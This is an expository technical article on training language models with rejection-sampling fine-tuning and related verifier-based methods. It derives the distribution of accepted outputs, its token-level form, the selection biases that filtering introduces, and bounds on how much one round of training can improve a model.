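# Training generative models on verifier-filtered data: how conditioning on success biases what is learned

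## How models are trained on outputs that pass a check

Training on verifier-filtered data is a way to improve a generative model without paying people to write examples. A developer has a model attempt a large set of problems, runs an automatic check on every attempt, and trains a model on only the attempts that pass. The method suits any task where a computer can easily tell a good output from a bad one, such as writing formal proofs that software can check, writing programs that come with tests, or solving mathematics problems with known answers. Developers of language models now use the method routinely, often alongside reinforcement learning that relies on the same checks.

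Given a problem x, a generative model assigns a probability p(y|x) to every possible output y, and running the model samples one output according to those probabilities. A language model generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so p(y|x) is the product of each token's probability given the problem and the tokens before it. Because outputs are sampled, two runs on the same problem can produce different answers, one right and one wrong, and a filter can choose between them.

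Developers usually train such a model by maximum likelihood. They collect problems x paired with outputs y and adjust the model's parameters, θ, to make those outputs as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log p_θ(y|x) over the dataset. The model learns to imitate the outputs, and the loss does not depend on why they are in the dataset or what the dataset leaves out. Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, pointed out that most mathematics datasets hold a single reference solution per problem, so the loss pushes all the probability onto that one even though other correct solutions exist. They had the model sample further solutions during training and learn from those that were correct or partially correct. The share of grade-school problems it could solve in at least one of 100 attempts rose from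 35.5% to 44.5%.

A verifier is a procedure that determines which samples the model should imitate by accepting or rejecting each output. V(x,y) is 1 if the verifier accepts output y for problem x and 0 if it rejects it.

In formal mathematics the verifier can be Lean, a language in which proofs are written as code and software checks every step. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) used Lean to collect new proofs of statements without needing a human proof of each. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run a function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the HumanEval benchmark, which has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. For mathematics with known answers,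 a script compares the last number in the model's solution with the answer key. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) also reran the arithmetic in Python and rejected solutions with calculation errors. Lean checks the whole proof, but unit tests check a program on only a few inputs, and matching the final answer alone doesn't check the reasoning.

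### The procedure

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) provides a good example because its training loop is simple and its settings are reported.

1. Choose problems. Each needs a verifier but not a worked solution. Singh and colleagues took 7,500 competition problems from a dataset called MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from one called APPS.
2. Draw samples. They drew 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is; lower values favour the likeliest tokens.)
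3. Run the verifier on every sample.
4. Keep the accepted samples, up to a limit. Easy problems yield far more correct solutions than hard ones, so they capped the number at ten per problem.
5. Train by maximum likelihood on what remains.
6. Perhaps go back to step 2 with the new model.

Steps 1 to 5 make up rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is supervised training on accepted samples only. Training maximises the average of V(x,y) log p_θ(y|x), where V(x,y) is the verdict, so rejected samples have weight zero.

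The base model, p0(y|x), is the model whose samples go through the filter. Practitioners often use the term more narrowly, for a model that has only been pretrained on a large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, uses it this way. The wider sense is more useful here because the sampled model may have had further training after pretraining, and may not be the model that is trained on the filtered samples.

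Sometimes a stronger model supplies the samples. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the large model Qwen3.7-Max attempt command-line tasks and trained the smaller Qwen3.5-27B on the attempts that passed every test. In this form of distillation, the teacher is the base model, and the student can learn solutions that it would hardly ever have sampled itself.

Self-training has no such outside help. Yuan and colleagues ran a single round on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They first trained a model on the human solutions, sampled 100 solutions per question from it, and kept one passing solution for each distinct list of equations. They then trained the original pretrained model on the human solutions and the new ones together, rather than on the accepted samples alone. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, an average of 53.3 of the 100 samples passed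 but only 5.25 were distinct, and test accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. With the 33-billion-parameter version, 88.7 samples passed but only 2.78 were distinct, and accuracy did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after), so a high acceptance rate is evidently not enough to make a dataset useful.

In multi-round self-training, each round's model generates the samples for the next, so the distribution being filtered keeps changing. Developers also have to decide which model to start training from in each round. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, restarted from the original pretrained model every time and trained it on the newest data, to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues did the same. They found that restarting did about as well on APPS as training the latest model further, but carried over much better to HumanEval.

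Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same verdicts on a different schedule. The model attempts a batch of problems, the verifier scores the attempts, and training updates the parameters immediately, so the next batch comes from the changed model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead keeps the sampler fixed until it has built a whole dataset, and only then trains. Singh and colleagues called this the key distinction. It also affects memory use. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, noted that PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically keeps four models in memory at once, whereas a method that separates sampling from training can load one at a time.

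In reinforcement learning, failed attempts can also affect training. Group-based algorithms, now common, compare several attempts at the same problem, so a failed attempt becomes less likely when others in its group succeed. The basic policy gradient (the direction in which expected reward rises fastest) is closer to training on filtered outputs. Zelikman and colleagues observed that with a reward of 1 or 0, it also gives failed samples no weight, and they described their own loop as an approximation to this gradient.

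### Where the method came from

The idea predates language models. Reward-weighted regression goes back to work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in 1997 and to work on robot control by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal in 2007. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) describes two alternating steps. First, the current policy (the rule that chooses actions) generates a batch of behaviour. Then maximum likelihood fits a new policy to that batch, weighting each action by the reward that followed. If rewards are 1 or 0, the weights keep or delete examples, so the algorithm becomes a filter. Some versions exponentiate the reward first, which gives a failure a weight of 1 and a success a weight of about 2.7, so the model still imitates its failures, but less than its successes.

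Expert iteration began with board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play Hex by imitating a slow tree search, which provided better examples because it looked ahead. The network then guided the next search, making it stronger. Polu and colleagues applied the method to Lean, where a language model proposed proof steps, a search assembled them, and only successful searches supplied new proofs to learn from. They made one attempt per round at each of about 25,000 library statements. Over eight rounds, the success rate of a single attempt on held-out statements rose from 56.3% to 62.6%.

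STaR, published the same year, used no search. A 6-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and Zelikman and colleagues kept the reasoning whenever the answer was right. The trained model scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. A problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to training, so for those problems they revealed the answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and deleted the hint from the training example.

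Three variants followed in 2023. Dong and colleagues built RAFT for chat responses. It uses a learned reward model to score K responses to each prompt on a continuous scale, then trains on the best one. Every prompt therefore yields a training example, even if its best response is poor, whereas a verifier can reject all K. Yuan and colleagues named the single-round method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues derived their loop, ReST-EM, from expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for fitting statistical models with hidden variables. Sampling and filtering produce a target distribution, and training moves the model toward it. They also made a fair comparison with human data, using about 5,000 problems with one solution each, and found that model-written solutions were better training material. They suspected this was because those solutions are closer to what the model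 already tends to produce.

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, September 2026) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as widely used, including as a warm-up before reinforcement learning. One example is *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a paper on a weather-reporting agent. Its 4-billion-parameter model earned full credit and used the required tool in 31.7% of attempts, and its 27-billion-parameter model did so in 55.0%. The developers kept at most two attempts per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, fewer turns and shorter responses. Such selection favors traits besides passing the check, and the trained model will imitate those too.

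Wu and colleagues tested whether training only on teacher attempts that passed gives better results than training on all of them. On tasks within one codebase, 25,400 of 35,100 attempts passed. Training on those alone gave a score of 56.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, compared with 56.0% for training on all attempts. On harder tasks spanning two codebases, only 3,500 of 7,100 attempts passed, and the scores were 55.4% with filtering and 53.2% without. Neither difference is large compared with the variation between repeated runs, but filtering removed about half the data from the harder tasks without visibly lowering the score.

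### Pass rate, pass@k and KL divergence

The pass rate of a problem is the probability that the verifier accepts one sample from the base model:

Z(x) = Σ_y p0(y|x) V(x,y)

A model's pass rate on a problem is the total probability it assigns to outputs that the verifier would accept. Pass rates vary widely within one benchmark. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single sample from their model Codex passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

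Pass@k is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of k independent samples. For the base model on a single problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − Z(x))^k

and the same formula holds for any other model with its own pass rate in place of Z(x). The problem at 0.005 looks hopeless on one try, yet 100 tries solve it about 39% of the time. Across HumanEval as a whole, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues drew n samples (200 in their case), counted the c that passed, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all failures. Putting c/n straight into the earlier formula looks equivalent but gives too low a figure on average.

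The third quantity compares whole distributions. The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, of q from p is

KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. For example, if q gives two possible outputs probabilities of 0.5 each and p gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(q‖p) is 0.51 and KL(p‖q) is 0.37, in natural logarithms. If p gives zero probability to an output that q produces, KL(q‖p) is infinite. An output that p produces but q never does adds nothing to KL(q‖p).

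Maximum likelihood minimises KL(data‖model), because the average of −log p_θ(y|x) equals that divergence plus a term that does not depend on θ. The loss is therefore large when the model assigns very low probability to outputs that appear in the data. Reinforcement learning often adds a penalty in the other direction, KL(new model‖initial model). Dong and colleagues chose that direction for RAFT's optional penalty because it discourages the new model from producing responses that the initial model would almost never produce.

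### Two problems

A small invented example can show most of what the filter does. In this example, the verifier only compares the final answer with the reference answer, so it does not check the reasoning.

| Problem | Kind of output | Probability under the base model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard correct solution | 0.60 | accept |
| A | Unusual correct solution | 0.20 | accept |
| A | Wrong answer | 0.20 | reject |
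| B | Sound correct solution | 0.04 | accept |
| B | Right answer by a lucky guess | 0.06 | accept |
| B | Wrong answer | 0.90 | reject |

The base model's pass rate is 0.8 on Problem A and 0.1 on Problem B. Problem A has two good routes to the answer, and the model uses one much more often than the other. On Problem B, the model's correct answers come more often from guessing than from reasoning.

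If we sample from this model and delete the rejected rows, the remaining data follow the success-conditioned distribution, which is the base model's distribution restricted to accepted outputs. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, summarized the instruction implicit in training on such data as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". The dataset mixes standard solutions, unusual ones, sound ones and lucky guesses, with no labels to distinguish them. It contains none of the wrong answers that make up nine-tenths of the base model's attempts at Problem B.

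## What distribution the accepted outputs follow

Suppose the base model writes one output for problem x and the verifier accepts it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this output was y:

p+(y|x) = P(accept | x, y) · p0(y|x) / P(accept | x)

The verdict on any given output is fixed, so P(accept | x, y) is just V(x,y), and the denominator is the pass rate Z(x). This gives

p+(y|x) = p0(y|x) V(x,y) / Z(x)

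The formula needs Z(x) to be above zero, so a problem that the base model never solves has no success-conditioned distribution. For the two-problem example, the formula gives:

| Problem | Kind of output | Base model | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard correct solution | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| A | Unusual correct solution | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| A | Wrong answer | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | Sound correct solution | 0.04 | 0.40 |
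| B | Right answer by a lucky guess | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| B | Wrong answer | 0.90 | 0 |

Filtering gives rejected outputs probability zero. It divides the probabilities of all accepted outputs by the same number, so their relative odds don't change. The standard solution to Problem A remains three times as likely as the unusual one. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) count this as an advantage in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. If a model assigns 100 times more probability to the sentence that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than to the same sentence about Africa, and both pass the filter, the ratio is still 100 afterwards, so filtering preserves the knowledge reflected in the model's probabilities. The same property is less desirable on Problem B, where the base model produces three lucky guesses for every two sound solutions, and filtering keeps that ratio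 in the training data.

The target distribution gives rejected outputs zero probability. But a language model trained on it computes token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so, as Kim and colleagues point out, fine-tuning can make a rejected output rare but cannot rule it out.

In practice, p0 must be the distribution the developer sampled from, including the effect of temperature. Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so their accepted solutions favoured likely tokens more than they would have at a temperature of 1. Selection after the check can change the distribution again. Keeping ten accepted solutions per problem at random preserves the relative probabilities of different solutions, but keeping one per distinct list of equations, as Yuan and colleagues did, does not. On Problem A, it would make the standard and unusual solutions equally common.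 When there are few samples, chance also affects which solutions appear in the accepted set. With 32 samples on Problem B, about three pass on average, and there is a 27% chance that none of the 32 is a sound solution.

### The smallest change that always passes

Many distributions produce only outputs that pass the verifier. On Problem A, a model could write the standard solution every time, or split evenly between the two accepted solutions. Of these distributions, p+ is the closest to the base model as measured by KL(p‖p0).

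The proof is short. Take any distribution p that gives probability only to accepted outputs. On those outputs p0 equals Z·p+, so

KL(p‖p0) = Σ_y p(y|x) log( p(y|x) / (Z(x) p+(y|x)) ) = KL(p‖p+) − log Z(x)

The first term is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p+. The second term does not depend on p. The minimum distance is therefore −log Z(x), and only p+ attains it.

The distribution of accepted outputs is 0.22 nats from the base model for Problem A and 2.30 nats for Problem B (nats are the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). Always writing the standard solution to Problem A would put the model 0.51 nats from the base, and an even split would put it 0.37 nats away. On Problem B, most developers would want a model that wrote only sound solutions, but that model would be 3.22 nats from the base, farther than the accepted distribution, in which 60% of the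 answers are guesses. The accepted distribution is the closest to the base model because it preserves the base model's habits, good and bad.

The reverse divergence, KL(p0‖p), could not rank these distributions, since it is infinite for all of them unless the base model always passes too.

The same identity shows how much filtering helps when some ideal distribution exists. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) deals with tokenization, where each text has one standard split into tokens but models give some probability to others. If the true distribution contains only standard splits, then conditioning on them reduces the model's KL divergence from the truth by exactly −log Z, however good or bad the model was. On Problem B, let the ideal distribution contain only sound solutions. KL(ideal‖base) is 3.22 nats and KL(ideal‖p+) is 0.92, a reduction of 2.30. The remaining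 0.92 is due to lucky guesses, which the verifier also accepts. The result requires the verifier to accept everything in the ideal distribution. If it rejects even one correct solution that the ideal includes, KL(ideal‖p+) is infinite.

When a filter accepts few outputs, the distribution of accepted outputs, p+, is far from the base model's distribution. Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B write 30-token texts and accepted only those containing the string "amazing". About 0.23% passed, so the KL divergence of p+ from the base model is 6.07 nats.

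The formula can also be used to check a trained model. If training has reached p+, the log-probability of every accepted output to a problem has risen by the same amount, −log Z(x). On Problem A, both correct solutions should gain 0.22. Suppose instead that the trained model writes the standard solution 95% of the time and the unusual one 5%. The standard solution has then gained 0.46 and the unusual one has lost 1.39, even though the pass rate is 100%. A developer can make this comparison on accepted samples held back from training, using only the probabilities that the original and trained models assign to them.

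### From whole outputs to single tokens

Training has to express p+ as a set of next-token probabilities. Let s be the text written so far, and let h(s) be the probability that the base model, continuing from s, ends with an accepted output. For a next token t, Bayes' rule gives

p+(t|x,s) = p0(t|x,s) · h(st) / h(s)

where st is the text with the new token added. Each token's old probability is multiplied by the chance of eventual success after the token and divided by the chance before it. Russo derives this for any sequence of actions. Probabilists know it as Doob's h-transform, and *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), which applies it to text that must obey a grammar, calls h the survival probability.

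Suppose a model starting a proof writes "try induction" with probability 0.3 and "guess" with probability 0.7, treating each phrase as one token. Half of the proofs that begin with induction eventually pass, compared with a tenth of those that begin with a guess. The chance of success before the choice is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. After conditioning on success, induction has probability 0.15/0.22, or about 0.68, and guessing has 0.07/0.22, or about 0.32. Multiplying these conditioned probabilities along a whole output recovers the original formula, because every intermediate h cancels, leaving V(x,y) at the end divided by Z(x) at the start.

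Induction becomes more likely under p+ because of what tends to follow it, although neither opening is correct or incorrect in itself. A model that reproduces p+ therefore needs some foresight, because it must estimate from the text so far how the possible next tokens compare in their chances of success. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a filter that rejects any text containing the word "malaria". Under p+, the words "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" already become less likely, although nothing forbidden has appeared. An earlier method, *FUDGE* (2021), got this foresight from a separate predictor of whether the finished text would have a desired attribute. When steered towards the topic of space, it produced the phrase "mysterious ship". The word "ship" was not on its list of space words, but the phrase leads easily to one that was.

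Blocking only the tokens that are already errors gives a different distribution, sometimes drastically so. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied software that forces a model's output to obey a grammar by removing illegal tokens at each step and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This amounts to setting h to 1 for every legal token. The paper measured the gap in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The gap reached 0.996 for strings of balanced parentheses written by Qwen3-8B. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for small sets of valid JSON strings (a common data format), where weighting each token by its exact chance of a valid completion removed the gap.

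In the "amazing" experiment, Kim and colleagues tried a cruder fix, letting the model write freely and forcing the word in as the last token if it had not yet appeared. Every output then passed, but the forced model was barely closer to p+ than the unfiltered model was. KL(p+‖forced model) was 6.06 nats, compared with 6.07 for the unfiltered model, because texts that contain "amazing" naturally tend to differ from other texts from the start.

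Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, there are fast base models and fast verifiers for which no fast token-by-token model can match p+. In their construction, the base model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the verifier accepts if the solution works, so only solvable puzzles appear under p+. A fast model that matched p+ would give positive probability to solvable puzzles and none to unsolvable ones before writing any solution, and computing that probability would quickly decide an NP-complete problem. Nie and colleagues show that exactly computing h, the probability that a partial output will end up accepted, is also intractable for general grammars, even when the base model picks each token independently of the others. These worst-case results imply that fine-tuning yields an approximation to p+, but they don't show how good it will be on ordinary mathematics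 or code.

There is some evidence that networks carry information about whether they will succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using its internal activations from before it wrote anything. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the classifier ranked a random success above a random failure 84% of the time, where chance is 50%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figure fell from 78% to 64% as the model's reasoning effort went from low to high.

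That result concerns the pass rate of whole problems, but in the token formula, only differences in h between continuations of the same text change the probabilities. If a problem is hard, every continuation has a low h, and the common factor cancels. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing these differences. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the difficulty of the question was known, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

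Developers can also estimate h directly. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) samples several continuations from each partial solution and trains a separate predictor on the fraction that reach the right answer. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no separate predictor, so the network has to learn h through its token probabilities, from which h can be partly recovered. If the trained model matches p+, then log p+(t|x,s) − log p0(t|x,s) equals log h(st) − log h(s), the change in the log-chance of success at that token. In the proof example, this change is +0.82 for induction and −0.79 for guessing. *EP-GRPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, uses this kind of log-ratio between the current model and a reference model to measure progress at each token without a separate predictor, and takes the direction from the verdict on the whole output.

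Everything so far assumes that the model alone determines what happens. This holds for text generation, where adding a token always has the same result, but it may not hold for an agent that uses tools. Russo warns that successful runs also contain lucky outcomes from the environment, which a trained model can't recreate. For example, an agent might need a file from a server that responds half the time. The server responds in every accepted transcript, but it still responds only half the time after training, so the agent passes at most half its attempts even if it has learned the accepted actions perfectly.

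### Dependences that selection creates

Filtering can make two previously independent features of an output depend on each other. Suppose the base model reasons soundly on a competition problem with probability 0.4 and, independently, recalls the final answer from pretraining with probability 0.5. Either is enough to get the answer right.

| Sound reasoning | Recalled answer | Before filtering | After filtering |
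|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| yes | no | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| no | yes | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| no | no | 0.30 | 0 |

Before filtering, 40% of solutions are sound whether or not the model recalled the answer. Among accepted solutions, 40% of those with a recalled answer are sound, compared with 100% of those without one. The difference arises because the filter removes every solution that has neither sound reasoning nor a recalled answer. Someone who saw only the accepted solutions might wrongly conclude that recall makes the model reason badly. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox, or collider bias.

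Conditioning on success can mislead evaluations as well as training. Researchers who test whether a model relies on its written reasoning often look only at questions it answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) argues that this restriction can create a correlation between relying on the reasoning and having a shortcut to the answer, even among questions of equal difficulty. Difficulty can separately distort the measurement because it affects both whether the answer is right and how the answer responds to the test.

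A generative model reproduces such dependences in its outputs. For example, suppose a base model doing a two-step calculation makes a sign error in each step independently with probability 0.1. Two sign errors cancel, so the final answer is right when the model makes neither (probability 0.81) or both (0.01). The pass rate is therefore 0.82, and about 1.2% of accepted solutions contain both errors. An error in the first step is followed by one in the second 10% of the time in the base model's outputs, but every time in the accepted data. The token formula gives the same result, because after one error, a second has a success chance of 1 and a correct step has a success chance of 0. A model that matched the accepted distribution p+ would make far fewer errors overall, but whenever it made an error in the first step, it would also make one in the second.

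The filtered data alone don't show that an association was created by filtering. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) states that a model trained on selected data learns P(Y|X,S), where S is selection into the dataset, rather than P(Y|X). *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) adds that two variables which are independent in the world can become associated in the trained model through this selection. To look for the effect, a developer can compare how often two features occur together in all samples and in the accepted ones, which requires keeping the rejected samples, or at least a random portion of them.

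### Two other targets

In its plainest form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards maximises only the pass rate. Every distribution that always passes achieves the maximum of 1, so p+ is one of many optima. Others include writing the standard solution to Problem A every time and always guessing luckily on Problem B. Where training ends up depends on the algorithm and the starting point. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover with GRPO, a common group-based algorithm, and no KL penalty. When they sampled 16 proofs of one test problem from the trained model, all 16 were identical. This was a single problem, but it shows that collapse onto one output can happen in practice. The repeated proof already had a high probability under the base model.

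Supervised training on a single reference solution also targets a single output. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) treats the distribution of the model's own correct outputs, p+, as the ideal and measures other training distributions by their KL divergence from it. Training only on the standard solution to Problem A gives a divergence of 0.29 nats, and training only on the unusual solution gives 1.39 nats.

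The other common target comes from adding a KL penalty to the reward. Training then maximises

E_p[V(x,y)] − β KL(p‖p0)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Define p_β(y|x) = p0(y|x) exp(V(x,y)/β) / Z_β(x), with Z_β(x) chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z_β(x) − β KL(p‖p_β), so for any β above zero the unique optimum is p_β. Accepted outputs have their weight multiplied by exp(1/β) and rejected outputs keep theirs. The odds among accepted outputs are therefore the same as in p+ for every β. Only the total share that passes varies:

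Accepted share = Z exp(1/β) / (Z exp(1/β) + 1 − Z)

| β | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

As β goes to 0, the accepted share goes to 1 and p_β tends to p+. Kruszewski and colleagues prove this limit and show that the total variation distance between p_β and p+ equals the share of p_β on rejected outputs. On Problem B, this distance is 0.55 at β = 0.5 and 0.0004 at β = 0.1.

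How small β must be depends on the pass rate. At β = 0.1, which Kruszewski and colleagues used as a strong penalty in one of their comparisons, the accepted share at the optimum is 0.99 for a problem with a pass rate of 0.005, but only 0.69 for one with a pass rate of 0.0001. A penalty that hardly affects most of a dataset can therefore keep the accepted share well below 1 on the hardest problems.

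With any positive penalty β, however small, p_β is the only optimum, and it keeps all accepted solutions in their original proportions, whereas at β = 0 all distributions that always pass are again tied. A small positive β may still do little to preserve those proportions during training, because the reward term dominates the gradient and pushes the model towards whichever accepted outputs it already favours. Whether a model keeps the variety in p+ therefore depends on the loss as well as the target.

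## How much one round of imitating successes can improve a model

A model that matched the success-conditioned distribution p+ would always pass on any problem with a pass rate above zero. One round of real training achieves much less. Yuan and colleagues' smaller model, for example, improved only modestly. Russo calculated exactly how much a model gains from conditioning on success at each choice it makes. This result helps distinguish the limits of the method from the difficulty of learning p+ with a finite dataset.

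### Gain, movement and influence

The result applies to any process made of successive choices. A state s is everything that has happened so far, and an action a is what the model does next. In text generation, the action can be the next token or, if we ignore the steps in between, the whole solution. As before, h(s) is the base model's chance of success from state s. Let h(s,a) be its chance once it has taken action a. The rule for tokens then reads

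p+(a|s) = p0(a|s) h(s,a) / h(s)

Conditioning changes the model's behaviour only if some of its actions succeed more often than others. Russo measures this variation by the action-influence,

I(s) = Var[h(s,a)] / h(s)²

where the variance is over the actions the base model might take at s. It is the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It is zero if every action gives the same chance of success, or if the model always takes the same action.

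The distance between the old and new behaviour is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ_a (p(a) − q(a))² / q(a)

Like the KL divergence, it is zero when p and q are equal and depends on their order. Dividing by q(a) makes it very large when an action has substantial probability under p but is rare under q.

Russo proves that three quantities are equal at every state:

( E_{a∼p+}[h(s,a)] − h(s) ) / h(s) = χ²(p+‖p0) = I(s)

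The left-hand side is the relative advantage, the proportional rise in the chance of success if the model draws one action from p+ and then continues as the base model would.

To prove this, we divide the rule for p+ by p0(a|s) and subtract 1, which gives p+/p0 − 1 = h(s,a)/h(s) − 1. Squaring both sides and averaging over the base model's actions turns the left side into the chi-squared divergence and the right side into the action-influence. For the relative advantage, the average of h(s,a) under p+ is the base model's average of h(s,a)² divided by h(s). An average square equals the squared average plus the variance, so the average under p+ is h(s) + Var[h(s,a)]/h(s), a relative gain of Var[h(s,a)]/h(s)².

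We can check this with the earlier example of a model starting a proof with induction or a guess. The average chance of success was 0.22 and the variance was 0.0336, so the action-influence is 0.69. If the model draws its opening from p+ and the base model finishes the proof, the chance of success rises to 0.37, a 69% increase.

Russo also shows that p+ solves an optimisation problem of the kind behind PPO and other trust-region methods. These methods estimate how much a new policy would gain at the states the old policy visits, and they limit how far the policy may move, because the estimate gets worse as the new policy reaches different states. Let d0(s) be the expected number of visits to s in the base model's runs and d+(s) the expected number in its successful runs. Then p+ maximises

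Σ_s d0(s) ( E_{a∼p}[h(s,a)] − h(s) )

over all policies p that satisfy

Σ_s d+(s) χ²(p‖p0) ≤ Σ_s d+(s) I(s)

To see why, let u = p/p0 − 1 and v = h(s,a)/h(s) − 1. Since d+(s) equals d0(s)h(s)/Z, the objective is proportional to the average of uv over successful runs, and the constraint limits the average of u² to the average of v². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of uv can't exceed the average of v². The success-conditioned policy has u = v, so it attains this bound.

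In success conditioning, the data determine how far the policy may move, whereas the developer chooses this limit in TRPO, an earlier relative of PPO. The limit on the right is exactly the distance that p+ moves, so the theorem shows that no other policy gains more, to first order, without moving farther, but not that this distance is a good one.

Exact conditioning also never lowers the chance of success from any state. Drawing one action from p+ and then following the base model succeeds at least as often as following the base model throughout. The same is true at each later step, so replacing every action raises the chance of success from s by a proportion of at least I(s). Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that repeated exact rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the base policy already takes.

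### From almost no gain to a perfect score

Russo illustrates the weakness of the method with a two-armed bandit, a problem with a single choice between two gambles. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505. The base policy picks each half the time, so its success rate is 0.5. The better arm accounts for 50.5% of those successes, so a policy that imitates them picks it 50.5% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.50005. The gain of 0.00005 is 1% of the possible improvement. Divided by the base success rate, it is 0.0001, which equals the action-influence.

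More data would make the better arm easy to identify but would not make the imitator choose it more often. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to take a larger step, which is to raise the factor p+/p0 to a power w before applying it to the base policy. With w = 100, the better arm would have probability 0.88 and the success rate would be 0.504. The paper proves that any such power improves the policy when the factors are exact, although the policy moves farther from the data. In its experiments with learned policies, performance rose with w up to a point and then deteriorated.

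Problem B is at the other extreme. If we treat a whole solution as one action, h(s,a) is 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one. The mean is Z and the variance is Z(1 − Z), so

I = Z(1 − Z) / Z² = (1 − Z) / Z

On Problem B, where Z = 0.1, the influence is 9, and a relative gain of 9 raises the pass rate from 0.1 to 1. On Problem A the influence is only 0.25, which is enough to raise the pass rate from 0.8 to 1. The gain is in how often answers pass the verifier, so lucky guesses and sound solutions both become ten times as likely on Problem B.

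Problem B gains so much because the model's actions determine the outcome, whereas the outcome of pulling an arm is random. Suppose a model chooses between two proof strategies that lead to success 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success would hardly change that choice, just as in the bandit. But the model also writes the rest of the proof, and some of the later tokens determine whether it is correct. Conditioning every token on success therefore still produces a proof that passes every time.

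### What training recovers of the possible gain

The jump from 0.1 to 1 requires a model that reproduces p+ exactly. Russo bounds the loss when it doesn't:

|pass rate of trained model − pass rate of p+| ≤ √(MΔ/2)

Here Δ is the excess loss, meaning the trained model's average loss on successful outputs minus that of p+ itself. Each output's loss covers all its tokens, so small errors add up. M is the largest value, over all states, of how often p+ would visit a state in use divided by how often that state appears in the successful data. For text, M is 1. The paper's main text inverts this ratio, but its proof uses the direction given here.

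If a solution has 500 tokens and the excess loss is 0.001 nats per token, Δ is 0.5 and the bound guarantees a pass rate of at least 0.5. At 0.004 nats per token, Δ is 2 and the bound no longer guarantees a pass rate above zero.

When each text has a fixed verdict, the identity that gave the distance from p0 to p+ also gives a stronger guarantee. The trained model's pass rate is at least e^(−Δ), where Δ is its excess loss, so the bound is 0.61 when Δ is 0.5. A developer can estimate this bound with the earlier check on held-out accepted samples. If training has raised their average log-probability by r, then Δ is −log Z − r, and the new pass rate is at least Z·e^r. On Problem B, a rise of 1.8 nats would guarantee a pass rate of at least about 0.6.

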